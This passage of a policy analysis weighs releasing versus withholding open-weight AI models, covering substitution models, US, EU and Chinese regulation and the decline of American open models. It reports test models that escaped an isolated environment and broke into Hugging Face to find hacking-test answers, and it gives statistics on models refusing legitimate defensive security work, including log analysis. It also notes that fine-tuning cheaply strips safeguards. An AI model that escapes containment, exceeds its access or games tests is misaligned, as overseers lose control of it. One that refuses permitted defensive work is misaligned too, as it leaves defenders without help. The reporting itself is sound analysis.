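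The six-month column is close to the lag AISI measured between closed and open models in hacking. But Commey warns against treating a release lag as the time an attacker needs. An attacker may steal a closed model earlier, or take months to start using an open one.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about head starts. It treats the release of a new model as a contest between an attacker trying to exploit software flaws and a defender trying to patch them. If both get the model together, the attacker benefits more, because the defender has to write, test and ship a patch, then wait for people to install it. Giving both sides better models therefore produced more attacks without much change in the defender's overall result. Attacks became less frequent when the defender had Claude Mythos Preview first and the attacker had only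 the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best head start was 24 weeks.

The attacker in this contest cannot find a substitute during the window, so λ in Commey's formula is zero. A 168-day window then succeeds 68% of the time at the baseline deployment rate. That falls to 58% with the baseline λ of 0.95, and to 49% if a substitute takes six months to arrive on average. Substitutes weaken the case for a head start, but they don't eliminate it unless they arrive very quickly.

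Neither calculation uses a measured value for how fast defenders act. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days to fix a known software flaw, which excludes the time taken to find it. They estimated what each model can do by asking another language model, GPT-5.1, to play a panel of five security experts. The 168-day figure is therefore no more reliable than Commey's numbers.

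### How a leadership benefit moves the threshold

Commey also calculates how quickly adversaries would have to find a substitute to make publishing better than withholding. If they could never find one, withholding would keep the capability from them for good, and publishing would usually be worse. Let θ be how much worse, as a share of the harm adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start.

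When adversaries can find substitutes, withholding prevents less of this harm. It fails to prevent a share λ/(λ + ρ), and publishing becomes the better policy once that share exceeds θ. Solving λ/(λ + ρ) = θ for λ gives the threshold:

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.6. With ρ at 0.35, the threshold is 0.35 × 0.6/0.4, or about 0.53 a year. So publishing is better if adversaries would take less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute.

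Now suppose that publishing also helps the country lead in open models, and that this benefit lowers θ to 0.4. The threshold falls to 0.35 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.23, so publishing is now better if adversaries would need, on average, up to a little over four years. The benefit changes the decision only when their average wait lies between the old cutoff and this one.

The benefit has to be large to have this effect. To lower θ by 0.2 in Commey's formula, a yearly benefit must continue indefinitely and equal a fifth of the yearly harm that adversaries could do with the model. A single model's lead rarely lasts that long. If the benefit ended after one year, it would have to equal about two-thirds of the yearly harm.

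The benefit must also be one that withholding would not bring. Closed models earn revenue too, usually more than open ones, so a government cannot count everything its AI industry earns as a benefit of release. Commey adds that a developer's ranking of the policies is a poor guide to society's. A laboratory that sells access may withhold too much, because it keeps the revenue while outsiders lose protection. A company may also publish too much if it does so to win customers or weaken a competitor, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

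Expected irreversible losses raise θ. If they are large enough, θ exceeds 1 and publishing is not the better choice, however fast substitution is. This might be true of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, and a leadership benefit of ordinary size would not change that.

Leading in open models can also change the rates. Commey notes that American support for open models may help defenders at home while also helping adversaries abroad get substitutes faster. When a country publishes excellent models, withholding similar ones therefore becomes less useful for everyone, including that country's own closed labs.

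### How far the results depend on the inputs

To compare all four policies, Commey used a version in which harm rises faster as adversaries pull further ahead of defenders. At the baseline, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate open release with safeguards. Controlled access came third and minimally restricted weights last. Commey had capped the window at two years and advises against treating its length as a recommendation.

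Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, trying 2,048 combinations spread evenly across a range for each, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy came first:

| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
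| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations. Its share more than quadrupled between the narrowest and widest ranges, although the baseline stayed the same. These shares count combinations within a set of assumptions that Commey chose, so a 44% share for open release with safeguards does not mean it has a 44% chance of being the right policy.

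Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases when adversaries found substitutes slowly and 12.9% when they found them quickly. This share varied much more with the harm that casual attackers could do, rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range to 38.2% in the highest. It also fell from 31.5% when the benefits of release were small to 6.5% when they were large.

Advocates of open models are right that the benefits of release belong in the decision and can change it. But they often overestimate the argument that foreign spies will get the capability anyway, because much of the value of withholding a model comes from stopping other people.

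Removable safeguards also worked better than their reputation suggests. A skilled adversary can strip them out in an afternoon, but many casual attackers never try, so at the baseline the safeguards made open release much less harmful. They lost this advantage when there was little casual misuse to deter.

The baseline favors open release in one respect, because it assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately. An intelligence service can find the hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3 more easily than a small hospital can. When Commey added delays of this kind to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than skilled adversaries did.

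Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different defenders need to get one they may lawfully use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested, working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and whether it is cheaper to turn a capability into attacks or into protection;
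- how often hosted services block legitimate defensive work, how quickly defenders can get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on their own machines.

The last of these became a practical problem in July 2026.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion. Its staff then wanted to use language models to reconstruct what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

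Hugging Face's staff first sent the material to closed models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

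The intruders were also closed models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were its own and that it had been testing them with reduced refusals. They had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders only after the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names an unreleased research model as the main cause and predicts that open models will soon reach comparable capability.

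The incident is good evidence that a defender can have an account with a closed service and still be unable to use it when it matters. Commey's rate for defenders should therefore depend on whether they can use a model for their work.

The incident is weaker evidence for publishing more models. GLM-5.2 was already available, so Hugging Face had a substitute the same day and would not have been hurt if some other model of similar ability had been withheld. A closed model might have done equally well if its provider had approved the work, but nobody ran the same analysis with one. Hugging Face also had the hardware and specialists to run a large model at short notice, which few of the dispersed defenders in Commey's comparison have. One incident cannot show how often such refusals happen or how much damage they cause.

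Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but the advice is sensible for any organisation that can afford to follow it.

### How often defenders meet refusals

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, partly measure the problem. They studied 2,390 requests that students made to language models during an American competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software.

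The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not, perhaps because attackers often claim to be authorised too. When the researchers removed the explanation from the requests that had one, their refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the services that defenders use now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Llama still refused some requests despite its open weights, though a defender could have trained it not to. None of the models refused requests to analyse logs, yet that was the task that failed at Hugging Face. Refusals probably depend more on whether the material contains live attack code than on what the defender calls the task.

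Governments can block defenders too. In June 2026 the Trump administration moved to restrict access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, arguing that it weakened American defences. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they also said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the worrying capability in Fable 5.

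If that is right, the restriction did little to stop attackers. But defenders could use the same substitutes, so the restriction may have hindered them less than the letter suggested, unless their employers or customers forbid Chinese models. The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Attackers had no ready substitute for that ability, so restricting Mythos 5 could have delayed them.

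### "The Open-Weight Paradox"

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader case against relying on restriction. Gomes argues that when governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people keep using AI through informal tools, foreign cloud services or suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes also argues that restriction makes countries that cannot train their own models more dependent on those that can.

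Commey and Gomes both consider the substitutes people turn to when a model is withheld. Commey asks how quickly each group finds one and accepts that withholding can be the better policy when adversaries are slow to do so. Gomes thinks people are likely to switch and adds that the authorities then lose track of them, a drawback Commey leaves out.

The evidence for that movement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites smugglers who got at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and the survey concerns office workers who used public chatbots against their employers' rules, so it does not show what a would-be attacker does when a laboratory keeps its weights private. Gomes's comparison of weights with encryption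 software is more persuasive. The United States tried to restrict exports of that software in the 1990s but failed because people could copy the code so easily.

Gomes also points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. Researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than 20 cents. Any closed model that customers can fine-tune has this weakness, but the provider can inspect the training examples and still controls the altered version.

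The argument about visibility has a difficulty, because if unsupervised use is the danger, open weights create it too. Gomes accepts this and proposes building the supervision into the chips. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body, which could limit any chip that failed to report. An international agency, modelled loosely on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would set the rules. Gomes concedes that older chips would stay outside the system for years and that governments could misuse the system for surveillance.

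The proposal also gives up some of the openness it is meant to protect. To prevent unauthorised copying, one of its rules would allow models at roughly today's frontier to run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Those models would no longer be open-weight, so for the most capable systems Gomes's proposal is close to controlled access, except that an international body would control access instead of the developer. Gomes concedes that limits on access can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme.

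## Whether concern about risk is what holds open development back

Commey and Gomes ask what would happen if governments or companies restricted open models. Critics of risk-first policy argue that attention to risk is already holding open developers back. They are right only if governments focused mainly on risk and this is why the United States publishes so few top open models. British ministers did focus mainly on risk in 2023, but the British and American governments had both changed course by early 2025. There is much less evidence that risk policy caused the shortage, although events in 2026 have made this more plausible.

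### From Bletchley to the AI Action Plan

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Every open model at the time had been trained with far fewer.

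Even in this period the American government chose not to restrict open weights. Biden's order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study them. In July 2024 the agency recommended watching for risks and leaving developers free to publish, because the evidence did not yet justify limits. In January 2025 the outgoing administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not on open ones. The Trump administration repealed Biden's order on its first day and dropped the export rule in May.

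Official emphasis shifted quickly from AI safety to opportunity in early 2025. In January the British government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan with 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data and adoption. At the Paris summit in February, which the French hosts had named the AI Action Summit, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that his speech was about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

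The institutes' work changed less than their new names suggest. Governments were still worried about risk, but about fewer kinds of risk. British ministers said their institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on crime and national security, but it kept testing models for dangerous abilities, as its American counterpart did. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the American change as an apparent move from AI safety to AI security.

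The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then adopted much of the critics' argument. The government's web page for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards. The plan's section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI left the decision to publish with the developer and told agencies to create a supportive environment. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, welcomed the plan in VentureBeat and urged American developers to drop the "open is not safe" narrative.

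Official documents have not always reflected officials' enthusiasm for open models. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that a 24-page White House technology strategy of August 2026 never mentions open weights. The strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect and no evidence of hostility.

### The return of testing in 2026

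Concern about risk returned to Washington in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. By May, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

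President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to build classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it does not distinguish between open and closed models.

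Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. All the models involved were closed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so the programme is voluntary in name only. Nobody has shown that OpenAI agreed out of fear, but the dates make the argument hard to dismiss.

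Agencies finished the voluntary framework by 1 August and previewed it to selected companies on 4 August. It covered only models that were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. The framework also said that it should not be read as restricting open models once they are released. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework was never meant to deal with Chinese laboratories, because it relies on voluntary cooperation.

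On the day of the preview, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted to make American open-source AI "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that this raised the awkward question of how the government would assess the risks of technology it was promoting. In the summer of 2026, then, American policy was stricter with closed models than with open ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the charge were right.

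The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A week later WIRED reported that officials expected to make the change within months. According to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), the fullest account of that report, the framework would cover open models once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, so if the framework is extended, an American open model good enough to compete with Kimi might be among the first it covers.

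Open developers still knew little about the review system in the autumn. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. On 29 September the White House issued another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), alongside an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Two weeks later the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models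 it covers.

Open developers may also owe some of their protection to one person, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump saw him as a protector of open-weight models, according to a November Reuters report that Deccan Chronicle published as *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026). A company planning a model that will take a year to build cannot rely much on protection that depends on one person.

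### What the laws require of open developers

The framework is voluntary, at least formally. The most important statutes are from California, New York and the European Union, and they mainly apply to models trained with a great deal of computing power.

California came closest to imposing a rule that open developers would have struggled to meet when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would also have been responsible for derivatives that other people had spent less than $10 million making. Removing a model's safeguards costs far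 less than that, so a developer who published a covered model's weights would have been responsible for versions that strangers had stripped of safeguards.

Legislators had softened the bill for open developers before passing it. An earlier draft required developers to be able to shut a model down, which worried open developers, and the final text applied this requirement only to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

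California adopted SB 53 a year later, and it has been in force since January 2026. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but does not ban risky releases. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report on each model when they release it and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

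Publishing a model's weights doesn't make the paperwork harder. It may even reduce reporting, because a developer who cannot see how people use a model will discover fewer incidents. A convincing risk framework is harder to write for an open model, since the developer cannot rely on monitoring customers or closing their accounts. But SB 53 lets each company set its own limits, so a developer willing to explain them can still publish.

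New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have raised the same difficulty as SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the act close to California's law. It now requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. That deadline is shorter than California's, but it is no harder for open developers because no developer can report an incident before learning of it.

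The European Union's AI Act explicitly exempts open models from some of its requirements. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They can skip this if they publish the weights, describe the model's design and use a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that makes large commercial users seek separate permission does not qualify as free and open-source, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably does not qualify.

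The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the systemic risks they create, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Protection against theft becomes pointless once the developer publishes the weights, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act ends that duty then. Reducing risks becomes considerably harder, because an open developer has to satisfy the regulator with measures that will still work after other people modify the model. The Act is the only law now in force, or about to be, that publishing weights makes materially harder to obey.

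How many open models are large enough to be affected? A common approximation for the number of operations used to train a language model is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text,

where the parameters are the weights that the model uses to process each token. Developers of three well-known open models have published the figures this needs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
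|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

These models are old, and the formula leaves out some of the later training that has become more important since. An American developer trying to overtake the best Chinese models of late 2026 could exceed California's threshold. But Chinese laboratories built their lead with models that would have fallen below both thresholds, so American laboratories could have published equally good models without taking on the heavier duties.

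### The timing of America's decline

Risk policy is probably not the main cause of the shortage of American open models, because they generally did better in 2023 and 2024 than after the policy changed. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 a year later, when Biden's order was in force and SB 1047 was before the California legislature. Chinese models took the lead in 2025 and 2026, when Washington was urging American companies to publish. Models take a long time to plan and train, so policy in 2024 could have reduced the number of releases in 2025, but it is a poor explanation for where American models stood at the end of 2026.

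American laboratories also began to share less of their work before governments focused much on AI risk. Delangue says the US led in open AI from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, and in March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley summit, it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. The GPT-4 technical report gave both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

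The charge could still hold in a narrower form, in which the laboratories' own fears held back open development. Anthropic has put safety at the centre of its public case since it was founded, and its reluctance to publish weights is consistent with that. But Anthropic also depends on revenue from a closed model. Either sincere worry or a wish to protect sales would explain its reluctance, so the reluctance does not show which motive matters more.

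### Cost, revenue and rivals

Money explains more of the record. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million for the final run alone, without salaries, failed experiments or data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models was growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that rate held, a comparable effort two years later would cost about $360 million. Jamison and Yu found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of current costs. That shortfall is a serious obstacle, because few companies can lose hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then do it again the next year.

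A company that sells access to its best model has another reason to keep the weights private, because any host could otherwise sell the same model for less. Google, for example, publishes its smaller Gemma models but keeps its flagship Gemini closed. A company that cared only about sales would make much the same choice, though concern about risk might also explain it, since less capable models are less dangerous.

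Meta is the most informative case because its position changed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, because building Meta's apps under Apple's rules had frustrated him. This commercial argument for openness held only as long as Meta had little to gain from keeping a model to itself.

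Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Meta then spent heavily on recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as the reason. He told investors the same day that Meta was also hesitant because some of its models had become too big for most people to run, and it wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, saying it hoped to publish later versions.

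Meta became cautious about open models while the federal government was moving in favour of them, and no new law explains the change. Zuckerberg's two statements from the same week show that safety and competition can both be reasons for a company's caution. Competition fits the timing better, because the change came when Meta had fallen behind and was starting to spend far more on its models.

Fear of helping rivals can include fear of helping China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military use. But an American company that withholds a model to avoid helping China now achieves little if a Chinese laboratory has published a better one.

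### Who publishes in the United States

Frank names Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma as the prominent American open model families. Several other organisations publish weights or have raised money to do so, and their finances help explain why.

| Organisation | Open models | Main source of money | Stated reasons for openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Selling AI chips | Helps developers build specialised systems, and teaches Nvidia what its future chips must do |
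| OpenAI | gpt-oss, from August 2025 | Subscriptions and API access | Makes AI available to smaller organisations and poorer countries, and spreads models built on democratic values |
| Meta | Llama | Advertising | Avoids dependence on a rival's platform and draws outside developers to improve its tools |
| Reflection AI | Open-weight models intended to compete at the frontier | Investors, with planned sales to large companies and governments | Gives the United States and its allies an alternative to Chinese open models |
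| Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle | OLMo, published with its data and code | Donations and grants | Lets scientists study and reproduce how a model was made |

Nvidia has the most dependable commercial reason to continue, because every popular open model, whoever made it, creates demand for chips to run it. OpenAI has to be more careful, since an open model that came too close to its paid ones would take customers away from them. Reflection has yet to prove that a company can pay for frontier models while giving away the weights. Ai2 does not need to make a profit, but it has far less computing power than the companies.

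OpenAI's gpt-oss is also a rare case in which we can measure how much concern about risk slowed an open release. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the model for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that they stayed below its own threshold for high risk, and published the weights on 5 August. Caution caused that delay of less than four weeks, but it does not explain why OpenAI had published nothing comparable in the previous five years.

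### How uncertainty can deter a release

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that risk policy holds developers back, because a company that cannot tell what the government will do may abandon a legal release. This is their best reply, and events in 2026 support it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what requirements a model had to meet for clearance. A developer of a closed model can offer it to a few partners while officials decide, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. An open developer can do that too, through its own service, but it cannot undo publication if officials object later.

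Open developers could suffer whether the framework exempts their models or includes them. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval, according to Fortune (2026). The officials who spoke to WIRED also worried that an approval available only to closed models might discourage American companies from making open ones. They recognised, too, that a test lasting up to 30 days could hold back development.

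Suppose that a finished model loses half its appeal every 84 days, in line with Zhang and colleagues' figure for revenue share, whether or not its developer has released it. A 30-day delay would then reduce the model's use by roughly 1 − 0.5^(30/84), or 22%. That is a substantial loss for a small company, but it is close to a worst case, since the government can run its tests while the developer is still running its own.

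Liability could matter more than delay. If a criminal modifies an open model and hurts someone, the victim may sue the developer for negligence, and courts have rarely had to decide how far a developer is responsible for what other people do with published weights. Suppose a company expects publication to bring it $30 million in goodwill, recruits and other benefits, but its lawyers estimate a 1% chance of a $3 billion judgment. The expected legal cost is also $30 million, which cancels the benefit of the release. The same legal risk would take only 3% from a closed model that earned $1 billion. Because open models earn so little, even a small legal risk can be enough to prevent a release.

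In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models (Reason, 2026). Proposed safe harbours would also address developers' fear of such penalties by protecting those who followed set precautions.

In at least one clear case, legal uncertainty led a company to hold back an open model even without a ban. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 then excluded European companies. But the main dispute was over privacy law, specifically whether Meta could train on Europeans' personal data, and a government that ignored catastrophic risk altogether could have caused the same uncertainty just as easily.

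### When companies give convenient reasons

Companies' explanations for releasing or withholding models are poor evidence of their motives, because each company has an incentive to give the reason that sounds best. A lab can cite safety when it keeps a model private mainly to protect its revenue, and a company that is behind can praise openness when its real aim is to undercut its rivals by giving away what they sell.

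A self-interested reason can still be a good one, so these motives are not evidence about the size of the risk. But they give equal reason to doubt a company that says it publishes less because of its own concern about risk and one that says it would publish more if governments were less concerned.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most revealing evidence is what companies do with old models. Publishing a closed model adds almost no risk once it has fallen well behind the models anyone can download, so a company that withheld it only for safety should be willing to release it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed long after better models were free to download. Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. If most laboratories keep even their obsolete models private, safety is unlikely to be the main reason. They might still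 fear exposing trade secrets or being sued over their training data, so researchers would have to ask about those concerns separately.

If the duties in the laws are a serious burden, open developers should keep their training runs just below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, much as firms in some countries stop hiring just before a headcount that triggers new labour rules. A cluster of open models just below a threshold, with no similar cluster of closed ones, would be good evidence that regulation shapes what developers publish. The models in the table are too few, and most are too small, to show this pattern.

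If officials extend the American framework to open models and announce a date, the change would provide a natural experiment. Researchers could compare American open releases before and after it with open releases from developers elsewhere, and with American closed releases, which the framework already covered. A fall confined to large American open models would support the critics, while a decline that began before the change, or that followed a fall in funding, would suggest that a lack of money was the cause.

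Internal records would be better evidence still, because a company that abandons an open release usually has minutes, legal advice and test results that could show whether the release failed a safety test, worried the lawyers or threatened sales. Companies have little reason to share these records voluntarily, but courts and legislatures can demand them. The House committees that asked American companies about their use of Chinese models could ask similar questions of the American laboratories that stopped publishing.

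## China's choices and American restrictions on Chinese models

An American laboratory that withholds a dangerous model achieves little if a Chinese laboratory soon publishes an equally capable one. Some defenders of open release argue that Chinese laboratories are certain to do so regardless of what Americans do, so restraint only gives away the market. Whether they are right depends on what the Chinese government will allow, which it has not decided.

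### What Chinese leaders have said

People who expect China to keep publishing models can quote Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Graham Webster notes in Tech Policy Press that this was part of the first of four points in the speech. In the second, Xi called for more awareness of risk and for "security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

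Neither half was new. The phrase about open source dates to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so the rule can cover accidents as well as attacks. Webster concludes that the government knows development and security can conflict, insists on both, and has not yet decided how to balance them.

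Webster also infers that Chinese officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped the companies from publishing the weights and did not. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change officials' minds, because anyone who used an open model to organise against the Communist Party would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds.

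This reasoning is sound for those three models but applies less well to stronger ones. Officials may have tolerated Kimi K3 because it was well behind the best American models at hacking and so not yet very dangerous. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, made this point to the South China Morning Post's Shen (2026). As open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, Witzke said, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Moonshot roughly reached that level in hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights in November.

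### Chinese limits since October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The banned technologies would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and those needing a licence would include AI that helps find software flaws.

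The export controls are unusually lenient on open release. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, the commerce ministry promised automatic licences to companies that open-source AI technology, so that in most cases they can export as soon as they file. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or to foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API or an app. But a company that installed the same model on servers abroad would be exporting technology and might need a licence.

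The ministry did not explain whether the automatic licence would also cover a model good enough at writing malicious code to fall under the ban. This is the hardest case, because a general-purpose model that is excellent at programming may also be excellent at writing malicious code. If officials read the ban broadly, it could stop the strongest open releases, but it will hardly affect those releases if officials apply it only to specialised hacking tools.

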